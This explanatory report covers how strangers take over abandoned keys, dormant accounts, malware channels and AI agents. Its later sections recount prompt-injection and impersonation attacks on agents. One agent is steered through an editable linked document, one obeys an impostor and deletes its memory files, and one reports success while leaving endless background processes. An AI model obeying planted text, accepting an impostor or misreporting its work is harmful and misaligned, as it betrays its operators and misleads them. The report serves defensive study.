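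| *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* | A Maps key belonging to a small family tyre shop in Brazil | About $14,000 |
| *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* (2026) | A Maps key from 2018 | $19,000 |

The software company's bill equals about 38 years of its normal spending. All three victims had a payment method that kept working. A thief gets much less from a closed company whose card no longer pays, unless it left a prepaid balance, as Tidewell did. Thieves looking for AI access therefore have good reason to prefer an active company's forgotten key to a closed company's.

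### Dormant accounts

A dormant account is one that still works after its rightful user has stopped using it. A stranger may be able to reopen it with a recovery message sent to a lapsed domain or phone number, or can log in if the old password has leaked or is easy to guess.

Intruders like dormant accounts because no one is there to notice the login. An active user might spot an unfamiliar device or messages they never sent. A dormant account may also date from before the organisation tightened its login rules, so it may have an old password and no second factor.

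An intruder who takes over a dormant account can sometimes register its second factor. In August 2022 the incident-response company Mandiant described how APT29, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, guessed the password of a mailbox that somebody had set up but never used. The organisation had begun to require a second factor, and its login system prompted each user to register one at the next login. The intruders registered their own device and used the account to enter the organisation's VPN.

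Dormant accounts can also let intruders back in after victims have responded to a break-in. In February 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners warned that the same group had regained access after victims ordered everyone to reset their passwords. The intruders had logged in to inactive accounts and followed the reset instructions.

The best-known case is Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals entered its network in late April 2021, and on 7 May an employee found a ransom note. The company shut the pipeline for about five days, and drivers in several states queued for petrol. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a US Senate committee in June that the attackers had used an old VPN profile that was not supposed to be in use. The profile required only a password, which Blount said was complicated, but the attackers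 already had it. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the US Department of Justice recovered about $2.3 million of it.

Microsoft disclosed a similar failure on 19 January 2024. From late November 2023, APT29, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, had tried common passwords on a number of its accounts. One password worked on an old test-environment account that had no second factor. The account itself was of little use, but the intruders also found an old test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used it to read the email of senior executives and of staff in the security and legal teams. Microsoft noticed the attack on 12 January, about six weeks after it began. The company said that its current rules would have required a second factor if the same team had set up the environment in 2024, but nobody had applied those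 rules to existing environments.

Both organisations were still operating and had an owner and staff to look after the account, but they neglected it. These cases are also relevant to organisations that have closed, where every remaining account is dormant and no one will investigate a strange login.

Figures on how often intruders use dormant accounts are hard to find. *M-Trends 2025* covers intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2024. Of those where Mandiant could establish how the intruder got in, 16% began with stolen credentials and 33% with software flaws. The 16% includes accounts in daily use, so the share that began with a dormant account must be smaller.

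### Expiry, revocation and offboarding

A key given an expiry date when it is created stops working even if everyone forgets about it. Tidewell's key for text messages expired this way on 30 June, five months after the company closed. Expiry is weak protection against a fast thief, though. A 90-day key that leaks at a random moment has 45 days left on average, and the decoy tests suggest that someone will try it within minutes if it appears on GitHub. A 90-day limit would still eliminate the keys that work years after a leak.

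Short-lived tokens shorten the window further. A program proves its identity to an issuing service, receives a token that lasts perhaps an hour, and requests another when that one expires. GitGuardian recommends such systems in place of permanent keys. A one-hour token that leaks at a random moment has half an hour left on average, and in most of the GitHub tests the first attempts came sooner than that. But a token that a stranger finds in an old repository or on an old laptop will have expired. A stranger who controls the program or its server will keep receiving new tokens for as long as the program runs and the issuing service recognises it.

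A provider can revoke a leaked key without waiting for the owner. Demir and colleagues mention that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to public leaks by disabling the key automatically, notifying the owner or both. In a joint study, GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to website certificates and found 2,600 certificates that were still valid in September 2025. They sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied. They then contacted the certificate authorities that had issued the certificates, which revoked them all.

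Providers can act only on leaks they learn about. GitGuardian found that 28% of the leaks inside its customers' organisations in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack (a chat service) and Jira (a task tracker), which public scanners can't access. Providers are also wary of cancelling a key that a customer's business depends on, since a false alarm could cause an outage. Google's block on dormant keys avoids most of that risk because it targets unused keys, but it would therefore miss a key that a forgotten program still uses every day.

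Offboarding means closing a departing person's accounts and replacing the keys they knew. It is the only one of these remedies that also deals with ordinary passwords, and it fails easily. In February 2024 CISA described how an intruder entered a state government's network through the VPN, using a former administrator's account that the organisation had not disabled after the employee left. The intruder then found a second administrator's credentials on a server that the first account could access. Neither account had a second factor.

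Outside contractors make offboarding harder because they hold their clients' keys on their own machines. GitGuardian found 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks by developers associated with 13 consulting firms, often in public personal repositories that the clients didn't control.

| Remedy | Does it work if the owner has disappeared? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Yes, if someone set it beforehand | A thief can use the key until that date |
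| Short-lived tokens | Yes, against old copies | A program that still runs can go on renewing them |
| Revocation by the provider | Yes | The provider has to learn of the leak |
| Offboarding | No | Someone has to know that the account or key exists |

A company that is closing can still do its own offboarding, and revoking keys is easier than it was while the company was trading. Revoking a key no longer risks an outage that matters, so the founder doesn't need to find every copy, only the list of keys in each provider's account. Closing the staff mailboxes before revoking the keys can lock the founder out of those accounts.

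## Who takes control of malware whose operators have gone?

Unlike a forgotten key, which does nothing until somebody uses it, malware keeps running after its operator has gone, and infected machines keep checking for instructions. Researchers, police, spies and rival criminals have all taken the operator's place. Malware therefore provides the longest record of what happens when a running program loses its operator.

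*How to Steal a Botnet and What Can Happen When You Do* (Kemmerer, 2013) defines a bot as a program that acts for a remote controller and a botnet as a network of infected machines under a malicious controller.

### How an infected machine finds its controller

Home routers and company firewalls usually block connections from outside, so an operator can rarely contact an infected machine directly. Instead, the machine connects to a command-and-control server at intervals to fetch instructions.

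The simplest malware contains one or more fixed domains or IP addresses. If its author stops paying for the domains, anyone can register them. If the police seize them all, the author loses the botnet.

Some malware writers therefore include a formula that calculates new domain names from the date. Every infected machine produces the same list on the same day, and the operator needs to register only one name on it. Anyone who studies the malware can also calculate the list. Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers from late 2008, worked this way. Phillip Porras's team at the research institute SRI International infected test machines with Conficker and moved their clocks forward to see which names it would look for on future dates, according to The Washington Post's *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (2009).

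In a peer network, each infected machine keeps a list of others and passes instructions on to them. The operator can send a command through any machine. There is no domain to buy, so a stranger who wants control has to join the network and send messages that the other machines will accept.

A bot can't distinguish an operator who has gone from a server that has briefly failed, so most bots try again later. Andromeda, a common type of malware in the early 2010s, restarts each time the user logs in. It also copies itself to USB sticks without an operator. Police arrested its alleged mastermind in 2017, but Computer Weekly reports that the malware turned up in 2021 on refurbished laptops that a UK government scheme gave to vulnerable children.

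The machine's owner often has no reason to look for the malware either. Some cheap Android TV boxes leave the factory infected. Quad9 (2026), a DNS service that refuses to look up malicious names, received roughly 330 million queries in the first half of 2026 for two domains linked to such boxes. Query counts can't show whether anyone still runs the servers behind those domains.

### What a sinkhole does

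Suppose a worm on 5,000 office computers gets its instructions from a single domain, and its author lets the domain expire. A researcher runs the worm on an isolated machine, sees which domain it contacts and registers that domain for the ordinary fee. The researcher then publishes a DNS record that points the domain to their own server, called a sinkhole. When the infected computers next check for instructions, they connect to the sinkhole, which records each computer's IP address and the time but sends no instructions. The researcher passes the addresses to internet providers, which can identify and warn the owners.

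If the domain has not expired, a registry or a court may transfer it to the defenders. However defenders get a domain, somebody has to keep renewing it. The security company whose two sinkhole domains So and colleagues bought had not renewed them. Other researchers tracked more than 620,000 domains that defenders or police had seized. More than 14% of those seized in the previous ten months had returned to the market, and criminals had bought some of them back.

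### Torpig

Torpig was malware that stole bank logins and card numbers. In January 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara calculated which domains it would contact over the following weeks, found that its operators had not registered them yet, and bought the names. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues report in *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (2011) that in ten days they observed more than 180,000 infections and recorded almost 70 gigabytes of data.

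Each bot sent an identifier, so the team could count machines. Counting IP addresses would have inflated the total to about 1.2 million, because many home connections change address often. Sinkhole figures based on addresses alone can therefore be several times too high.

The bots accepted any server that replied in the right format, so the team could have given them new instructions. An empty configuration file might have stopped some of the theft, but *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, the team's first paper, explains that nobody could predict its effect on, for example, a computer in a hospital. The team instead had its server reply only that there was nothing new, and gave what it learned to affected banks and law enforcement.

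Torpig's operators were still active, so they could take the botnet back. Dark Reading reports that they did so after the ten days, using other malware on the same machines to install a new version of Torpig with a different formula.

### Conficker

Conficker's first versions each generated about 250 domain names a day. Zeigast, in *Conficker Sinkhole*, describes how defenders automated the registration of 500 names a day and directed the infected machines' requests to a web server. At a retail price of $10 a name, registration would cost about $1.8 million a year. The defenders, who became the Conficker Working Group, instead got ICANN and the registries to cooperate.

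The worm's author responded in early 2009 with a version that generated 50,000 names a day. Registering them all at the same price would have cost defenders $500,000 a day, while the author still needed only one. Registries in many countries joined the effort to block the names, but the new version could also spread instructions through a peer network.

iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* summarises the group's own review. The group considered its greatest success to be keeping the author from controlling the botnet, and its greatest failure to be leaving the infected computers uncleaned. The claim of success is slightly generous. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, another version became active on already infected machines in April 2009, when the domain blocking was in place. It removed itself in May but left the peer network behind.

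Conficker also blocked infected computers from reaching websites that could help remove it. Millions were still infected in January 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011). Nobody has identified Conficker's author, who made little use of the botnet. The sinkhole could not clean machines whose owners never acted on a warning.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm looked up a long, meaningless domain that nobody had registered. He bought the domain for about $10, planning to set up a sinkhole and count infections.

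The purchase stopped most of WannaCry's spread. Before encrypting anything, the malware tried to contact the domain, and it shut down if it got an answer. The author may have intended this to detect researchers' isolated machines, some of which answer every request. Hutchins did not know what the registration would do until afterwards. A different program might have reacted to the answer by deleting files, which is a good argument for the Santa Barbara team's caution.

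The domain did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted or protect computers that couldn't reach it, such as those on some company networks. It also had to stay online, and attackers soon tried to overload the sinkhole with traffic. If they had succeeded, dormant copies of the worm could have started encrypting again.

### Police operations

Police can seize the operator's servers as well as the domains. Operation Endgame is a series of joint actions by European and North American police against malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer. In May 2025, it took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and led to international arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Europol.

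In 2017, police and their partners directed 1,500 Andromeda domains to sinkholes, and Microsoft counted about two million infected IP addresses in 48 hours. Police could order the registries to hand over domains, but they had no similar way to make the owners of infected computers clean them.

### Why sinkholes usually only observe

A researcher who controls a bot's domain could often command the bot to delete itself. In many countries, however, changing a program on someone else's computer without permission is an offence, even if the change would help. The researcher can't easily ask permission, because an IP address doesn't identify the owner. Removal may also crash a machine that does important work, and it doesn't fix the weakness that let the malware in.

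The French security company Sekoia faced this choice with PlugX, spying software linked to China. One version spread by USB stick and took its instructions from a single IP address, which its operators had abandoned. In September 2023, Sekoia obtained the address for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted it every day, and about 2.5 million did so over six months. PlugX had a built-in command for deleting itself, which Sekoia could have sent to all of them.

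Sekoia instead offered national authorities a way to clean machines in their own countries. French police began doing so in July 2024. In the United States, the FBI tested the command, obtained warrants and removed PlugX from 4,258 computers and networks by January 2025. The owners' internet providers then notified them.

Police had already removed malware on a larger scale. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers. After police seized its servers, German investigators sent out an update that uninstalled it on 25 April 2021. In August 2023, the FBI found more than 700,000 computers infected with Qakbot. It redirected infected machines to its own servers and sent them an uninstaller, which left in place any other malware that criminals had installed through Qakbot.

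### Spies who use other people's infections

In January 2023, Mandiant reported that a group it suspected was Turla had re-registered at least three expired Andromeda domains. Turla, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, is a hacking group that the US government attributes to Russia's security service, the FSB.

In December 2021, someone at a Ukrainian organisation plugged in a USB stick carrying several kinds of old malware. The user opened what looked like a folder, which installed a 2013 version of Andromeda. The malware began contacting its domains. Some of these had expired, and researchers already held others. On 19 January 2022, somebody registered one of the expired names.

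The malware kept contacting its controllers for months, but little else happened. On 6 September it downloaded a program that surveyed the computer and its network, and two days later it downloaded another that let the intruders collect documents. They took only files created since the start of 2021. Mandiant found several infected hosts but saw only one receive Turla's tools. The servers that delivered the tools were online for a few days at a time, then offline for weeks.

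The dates in Mandiant's report don't support Computer Weekly's account that Turla spread the USB sticks itself, since the infection came before the re-registration. John Hultquist of Mandiant said in CyberScoop's *Notorious Russian hacking group appears to resurface with fresh cyberattacks on Ukraine* that the group had avoided spreading its own malware and could still choose its victims from those someone else had infected. A security team that found the infection would probably have taken it for old, minor criminal malware. The 2017 police operation had seized 1,500 Andromeda domains, but a few that remained available were enough for Turla.

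Turla also takes over malware whose operators are still at work. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) estimates that Turla used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years. One was Storm-0156, a Pakistani espionage group. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, found Turla on 33 of that group's command-and-control servers, starting in December 2022. By April 2023, Turla had moved from the servers to the Pakistani operators' own computers. Black Lotus Labs thinks hackers' machines are easy targets because hackers avoid security software, which might report their tools to its maker.

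Turla used those servers to send its own malware to Afghan government networks that the Pakistani group Storm-0156 had already broken into. In India, Turla mostly copied data that Storm-0156 had stolen. Black Lotus Labs saw no Turla malware enter Indian networks, while Microsoft saw one case. Microsoft also found that Turla used a criminal botnet, Amadey, to reach selected Ukrainian military devices in March and April 2024.

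An intruder who uses another group's infections gets in with little effort, and investigators may blame the other group. But Microsoft points out that the other group may not have infected the victims the intruder wants, and that its mistakes may set off alarms that expose both groups. Turla had to break into Storm-0156's servers, but only had to buy the Andromeda domains.

### Buyers of criminals' old domains

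Criminals often break into a website and add a line of code that fetches a script from their own domain. If the domain expires, the line remains, and visitors' browsers keep requesting the script. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes three buyers who register such domains and send the visitors to advertisements, scams or malware. Together they hold thousands of domains, which appear in code that other people planted in tens of thousands of hacked websites.

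Infoblox believes these buyers watch hacked websites much as security companies do, and register a domain when it expires. One, which Infoblox calls Stuffy Squirrel, has been active since at least 2020 and controls over 500 domains. One of its domains once belonged to a campaign that infected thousands of WordPress sites, and another to thieves who stole card numbers from online shops. Stuffy Squirrel returns its own script only if a request matches the exact address that the earlier criminals left in a hacked website's code. Any other request gets a harmless drawing library, so a security scanner that visits the domain directly finds nothing wrong.

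When several buyers have domains on the same website, they compete for each visitor, and which one succeeds may depend on timing or the visitor's device. Domains also pass from one buyer to another over the years.

Shady Squirrel, the buyer that took over a marketing start-up's script domain, has acquired more than 700 domains since 2023. In 2026 it sold visitors to SocGholish, a criminal group that tricks people into installing fake browser updates. Police had recently disrupted SocGholish's own network in Operation Endgame, but the code that brought in these visitors led to domains that SocGholish did not own. Infoblox reports that these visitors helped SocGholish return on a large scale in less than a month.

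### Backdoors with an abandoned back door

A web shell is a page that an intruder hides on a hacked web server to control the server through a browser. Many intruders download ready-made shells, some of which contain hidden code that reports each new installation to the person who wrote the shell. That person can then use servers that other people have hacked.

watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors* examines what happens when the authors' domains expire. The team collected as many web shells as it could find, extracted the domains they contacted and registered more than 40 that were available, for about $20 each. More than 4,000 hacked systems reported to them. They included four government systems, among them Nigeria's Federal High Court, and universities in Thailand, China and South Korea. If all the names cost the same, watchTowr paid roughly 20 cents for each system.

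One shell accounted for more than 3,900 of the hacked sites. A few domains received nearly all the traffic, as with the expired domains So and colleagues studied.

The kind of access varied by shell. The most common one loaded an invisible image from its author's domain whenever someone opened the shell's page. That request revealed the hacked website but not always the shell's full address. Another shell sent its full address and password in plain text, so whoever received them could log in. watchTowr returned only error messages from its servers, because it could legally record requests from the hacked systems but not run code on them.

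The shells sent reports when somebody opened them, so although their authors had gone, many probably still had a user, perhaps the intruder who installed them or an administrator who had found them. Some requests came from people testing the shells on their own computers. watchTowr handed the domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs sinkholes, because letting them expire again would have repeated the authors' mistake.

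### Botnets that compete for the same devices

Someone can take over a botnet of cameras, routers and video recorders without buying a domain. The malware often disappears when a device restarts, but the weakness that let it in remains, so the next botnet to find the device can infect it. Many of these bots also shut down rival malware and block the route they used to get in.

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged a man in Oregon with running Rapper Bot, a botnet that customers hired to overload websites. Investigators had taken control of its servers and ended its attacks, but they could not repair the infected devices. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, the operators of a competing botnet, Aisuru, quickly took over devices that the police had left without a controller. Aisuru later launched some of the largest attacks on record.

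### Noticing first, and paying

Price rarely decided who took over an abandoned channel. Sekoia paid $7, watchTowr about $20 per domain name and Hutchins about $10, which any spy or criminal could have afforded. Price mattered only for Conficker, because the defenders needed every domain name to shut out its author, who needed just one.

Control depended largely on who noticed that a channel was available and had a reason to want it. A security company might have registered the Andromeda domain before Turla did in January 2022, as others had done with similar names. watchTowr could buy more than 40 domains because no one else had taken them, although the old web shells were easy to find.

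These cases give a distorted picture of how often someone takes over abandoned malware. A takeover leads to a police announcement or a company report, while malware that contacts an unregistered domain for ten years without an answer usually leads to neither. Infoblox says that requests to expired and unclaimed domains go unanswered. Nobody has counted how many infected machines are sending such requests.

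### Signed commands

Malware authors can sign their commands, as software makers sign updates, so that infected machines ignore any command without a valid signature. A stranger who registers the malware's domain then can't control the machines, but can count them and keep the operator's commands from reaching them.

Conficker would run a downloaded file only if its author had signed it, so the people who registered its generated domains could not make it do anything, including uninstall itself. It went on scanning for new victims and blocking security websites, and nobody could stop it centrally. CAIDA, a US centre for internet research, overlooks the signature requirement when it describes Conficker as designed to become a botnet commanded by whoever registered those domains.

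| Malware | What the newcomer acquired | Could the newcomer give orders? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpig, 2009 | Generated domains | Yes | Researchers recorded data until the operators returned |
| Conficker, 2009 | Hundreds of generated domains a day | No, commands were signed | Machines stayed infected for years |
| Andromeda, 2022 | At least three old domains | Yes | Turla spied on one organisation |
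| PlugX, 2023 | One IP address | Yes | Sekoia counted machines, and police later cleaned some |
| Web shells, 2024 | More than 40 expired domains | On some systems | watchTowr recorded requests and gave the domains to Shadowserver |

Mozi, a botnet of routers and video recorders, used signed commands and a peer-to-peer network, so there was no domain to take over. In August 2021, the Chinese security company Netlab reported that police had arrested its creators. By then it had infected about 1.5 million devices. Mozi gained no new features but kept spreading for two more years, because each infected device could find and infect others by itself.

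In August 2023, Mozi's activity collapsed, first in India and then in China. The security company ESET found that somebody had sent the infected devices a validly signed update that shut the malware down. ESET concluded that the sender was either one of the original creators or the Chinese police, with the creators' cooperation. A researcher without the private signing key could not have sent that update, however well they understood Mozi.

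Someone can still steal or seize the private key, and the key protects only the malware's commands. A rival who can't forge a signature may still be able to enter the device through the weakness the malware first used, delete the malware and install their own.

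## Which parts of an abandoned AI agent can a stranger take over?

Unlike the devices in the Mozi botnet, an AI agent that takes instructions from emails, chat messages and files usually doesn't check them for a signature. Its language model receives both the operator's instructions and a stranger's text as words, and may act on either. A stranger can therefore gain control through any part that supplies the agent with text, as well as through its passwords and keys.

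OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent, has most of these parts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents and gave 20 researchers two weeks to try to make them misbehave. Each agent ran around the clock on its own rented virtual machine, used a language model from an outside provider, and had access to email and the chat service Discord. Files on the machine held the agent's memories, personality and operating instructions, and the agent could rewrite all of them.

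Every 30 minutes, OpenClaw prompted the model to check a list and deal with anything that needed attention. The operator took no part in this check, so it could continue after the operator's death until the server or the model key stopped working. Scheduled tasks often failed during the study, though, and a person had to restart them.

| Part | What survives the operator | How a stranger gets it | What the stranger gains |
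|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | A key, until it expires or the money runs out | Finding a copy of the key | Free use of the model |
| Host machine | A server, until the paid period ends | Resetting the hosting password through a lapsed email domain or recycled phone number | Everything on the disk, usually including the other keys |
| Instruction and memory files | All of them, while the disk exists | Controlling the host, or persuading the agent to edit them | Lasting influence over the agent |
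| Skills | Saved copies, and the addresses of any that the agent downloads again | Claiming the publisher's old account name | Instructions to the agent, and sometimes scripts that run on its machine |
| Tool servers | Their addresses in the agent's settings | Registering an expired domain | The text that the tools return and the data that the agent sends them |
| Accounts | Open accounts, until the provider closes them | Resetting the password or finding a token | The agent's name, contacts and past messages |
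| Wallet | The money | Finding the private key | The money |
| Operator's channel | A mailbox or chat that the agent still checks | Registering the mailbox's domain, or posing as the operator | The operator's authority |

### Paying an agent's bills

Paying for an agent's model key and server can keep it running but doesn't give the payer any authority over it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of design fiction, describes agents that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can switch off. Such an agent freezes when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction, and anyone can revive it, even decades later, by sending it money. The paper builds on real agents that hold their own wallets. Some of these agents keep their wallet keys in sealed hardware, where even the person who set up the agent can't read them.

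Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that would keep agents from becoming ownerless by passing each one to a named heir when its owner dies. They also describe how a thief could bribe the witnesses who certify deaths and inherit a living person's agents, a weakness that account recovery already has.

### Skills and tools from other people

An operator can choose every supplier carefully and still leave the agent exposed, because suppliers disappear too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists claiming an abandoned account name as one way to take over a trusted skill, and Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills vulnerable to this. Removing a malicious skill from its marketplace doesn't remove it from agents that have already installed it, and an abandoned agent has nobody to delete its copy. In one campaign that the security company Zenity Labs reported, the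 platforms deleted the malicious skills within 12 hours of a warning, but copies remained on users' machines.

Tool servers can run on the agent's own machine or elsewhere on the internet. To use a remote server, the agent needs only a web address in its settings. Li and Gao explain that the program running the agent fetches the tool descriptions again whenever it restarts. A stranger who has taken over the address can therefore send the model new text without anyone installing anything.

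A hijacked server can also interfere with the agent's other tools. In one experiment, two servers each offered an email tool with the same name. The model selected one, but the program, Cursor, ran the other. A stranger's tool could intercept messages this way. Cursor's developers accepted the report but classified the behaviour as a functional issue.

By default, the programs in the study ask the user to approve each tool call, but they can also run in an automatic mode. An unattended agent would stall at the first request, so if an abandoned agent still does useful work, its operator probably switched approval off. Switching it off also removes the safeguard most likely to stop a stranger.

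Remote tool servers often become unreachable. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 servers on the open internet (41.6%) were unreachable when scanned again about three days later. Many were short-lived deployments on shared hosting. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) also reports listed servers that returned only errors or no reply, which may mean nobody maintained them. A stranger can claim a server's address only if its domain expires or its hosting company reissues the name, so these findings don't measure how many servers could be taken over.

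### Using up, steering and replacing an agent

A stranger might only use up an abandoned agent's resources, such as its model credit or storage. The agent is not captured in this case, because it does the same work as before until something runs out. A stranger might instead steer the agent through what it reads, so that it works for them with its own tools and permissions, or replace it by taking over its accounts and acting under its name. Both count as capture, because a third party then decides what the agent or its replacement does.

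No documented takeover of an abandoned agent has come to light. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an abandoned agent has no operator to report one. The available evidence comes from experiments and from agents whose owners were still present.

Shapira and colleagues used up resources in several ways. In one, a researcher asked two agents that belonged to other people to reply to each other's messages, and the exchange went on for at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure use. That is under 7,000 tokens a day, which would drain a prepaid balance very slowly. A thief who copied the key could drain it much faster, as shown by the thieves who sent 61,000 requests in three hours.

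Other requests did more damage. When a researcher asked an agent to keep watching a file, it set up two background programs that would never stop, then reported success. Another researcher sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. If an abandoned agent took its orders by email, a full mailbox could cut it off from everyone, including anyone trying to take it over.

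A stranger who took over a web page linked from an abandoned agent's memory file could steer the agent by editing the page. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord group and to save a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on a public website, and the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. When reminded of the date, the agent tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the group after the researcher added them to a list of banned members, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

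The researchers' cruder attempts failed. The agent identified encoded text, instructions inside an image and messages made to look like system commands as attacks, and it refused more than 14 variations of one approach. The study describes individual cases and gives no success rates, so it shows that steering is possible but not how often it works.

The researchers also showed how a stranger could take over an agent by posing as its owner. One of them changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In a channel where the agent had already refused the researcher's requests, it noticed that the permanent user ID did not match. In a new private channel, it accepted the name without checking. It then followed orders to delete its memory and instruction files, change its own name and give the impostor administrative access. If the agent were abandoned, its operator would not be there to object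 or restore the files.

An owner can undo a good deal of harm with little effort. In another test, a researcher complained that an agent had published their name, and rejected every remedy it offered until it agreed to leave the Discord server. The agent's owner then told it that the server was its own, and it stayed. The study also found that the agents seldom pursued goals without detailed instructions and tended to ask their operators what to do next. An abandoned agent that asks such questions may act on replies from whoever now receives them.

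An abandoned domain has already been used in an attack on a working agent. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security published a weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's system of agents for sales and customer service. They put hidden instructions into a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it collected customers' email addresses and tried to send them out as part of a request for an image. Salesforce's pages could load images only from approved sites, but the researchers registered an expired domain that was still on the approved list (Willison, 2025).

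The expired domain received the stolen data but did not steer the agent. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce has since recovered the domain and now prevents its agents from sending output to addresses it doesn't trust. Noma said the model could not distinguish the data it was processing from instructions it should follow.

*Dangling DNS* (Bachu, 2026) describes how a stranger might use an abandoned name to steer an agent directly. The stranger takes over a company's forgotten subdomain and hides instructions in a page there. When an agent summarises the page, it follows the instructions and reveals internal documents that it has permission to read. The scenario is hypothetical, and its publisher, Akamai, sells a service for finding dangling records. However, each step has a precedent in either recent subdomain takeovers or Noma's test.

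### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that a key visible in the site's web code gave anyone access to its whole database, because the database had no rules about who could read or change what. Wiz reported the problem on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours later, on 1 February.

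The database contained about 1.5 million tokens, one for each registered agent. Anyone who copied an agent's token could replace that agent on Moltbook, posting and sending messages as it, but the token did not give access to the agent's server or its other accounts.

The same fault allowed the other two outcomes. Some of the 4,060 private conversations between agents contained keys for OpenAI's models, which a stranger could have used at the owners' expense. After Moltbook blocked access to the tokens, outsiders could still edit posts, as Wiz proved by changing one. Thousands of agents read those posts, so a stranger could have tried to steer many agents at once by adding instructions to popular posts.

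About 17,000 people had registered the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents a person could register or check that an "agent" was a program. Wiz found that the agents were exposed but did not show that anyone had abandoned them. Someone who registers dozens of agents will probably not look after them all for long, but nobody has counted how many still have an attentive owner. Wiz's timeline lists repairs to the database but no replacement of the tokens, so a token copied before the repairs may still have worked afterwards.

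### Company agents whose makers have left

In ordinary business, the closest thing to an abandoned agent is one whose creator has left the company. Obsidian Security's *Orphaned and Unsanctioned AI Agents* (2026) defines an orphaned agent as one that keeps running after its creator's account is gone. Employees can build agents in tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio without IT's help. When they leave, the company closes their accounts, but the agents' own access to company systems often stays valid.

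Some agents use their creator's access for everything they do. If the creator was an administrator, any colleague who can open the agent may be able to see records that they can't see from their own account. A colleague, or an intruder using a colleague's account, could exploit an orphaned agent this way without stealing a password from it.

Obsidian Security sells a product that finds such agents, and the figures it gives are anecdotes from unnamed companies. One company found 377 agents it had not known about, and another had 2,500 before it began keeping a list. Neither figure shows how many of the makers had left.

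The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Only 21% said their organisation had a formal process for retiring agents. The alliance calls the resulting build-up of unused agents with live permissions "retirement debt". It also announced that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, but the underlying survey result is that 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. These agents weren't necessarily abandoned, because the people who made them may still work at the organisation. Token Security, which sells agent security products, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

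Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity. A replaced agent could be hard to spot in those organisations.

An orphaned company agent differs from Tidewell's because the company still exists and pays for the model and the server. The agent can therefore run for years, whereas Tidewell's stopped when the prepaid balance ran out. But the company can also switch the agent off as soon as someone finds it. Obsidian recommends comparing a list of all agents with the staff directory, and giving each agent a named owner and an expiry date. Of these measures, only the expiry date still works if everyone forgets the agent.

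### An operator dies

Suppose a volunteer named Ines Calder organises a bird count on an estuary. Her agent reads the sightings that volunteers email to it, enters them in a spreadsheet and sends a summary to 60 members every Sunday. She has paid for its server until the end of December. Its model account holds $90 in credit, which will last about 300 days at roughly 30 cents a day.

She dies on 3 March. The summaries keep arriving, and the members assume that someone else on the committee has taken over the job.

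The agent formats the summary with a skill that it downloads from GitHub whenever its server restarts. The skill's developer renamed his account last year, but the agent still uses the old address. GitHub hasn't retired the old account name because so few people use the skill. In May a stranger claims that name and creates a repository with the same name as the original. The stranger doesn't know about the bird count and wants to reach any agents that still load the skill.

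In June the hosting company restarts the server for maintenance, and the agent downloads the stranger's version. That version contains all the original instructions plus a new one to end each message with a link to a betting site. The agent is now a captured agent, running on Ines's server with her credit, and the members receive the link from an address they have trusted for years.

The agent also requests tide times from a tool server that a small company used to run. The company's domain expired, and since April the summaries have left out the tides. In July an investor buys the domain and fills it with advertisements. The agent can't use an advertising page as a tool, so nothing changes. If the buyer had noticed the agent's requests and set up a working tool server, the agent would have loaded the server's tool descriptions at its next restart, and the buyer could have tried to steer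 it too.

In August the stranger adds a script to the skill that copies saved passwords. The agent runs it after the next restart, and the stranger logs in to the agent's mailbox and changes the password. The stranger then writes to the members, asking for donations to a memorial fund that doesn't exist. The agent can no longer read or send email, but it keeps checking the mailbox until its credit runs out in late December. The messages to the members continue after that.

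Saving a copy of the skill or pinning its commit hash would have prevented this, although with a pinned hash the agent would have sent a badly formatted summary or none. Pinning would not have protected the tool server's address, because the server's replies are live and have no fixed hash.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

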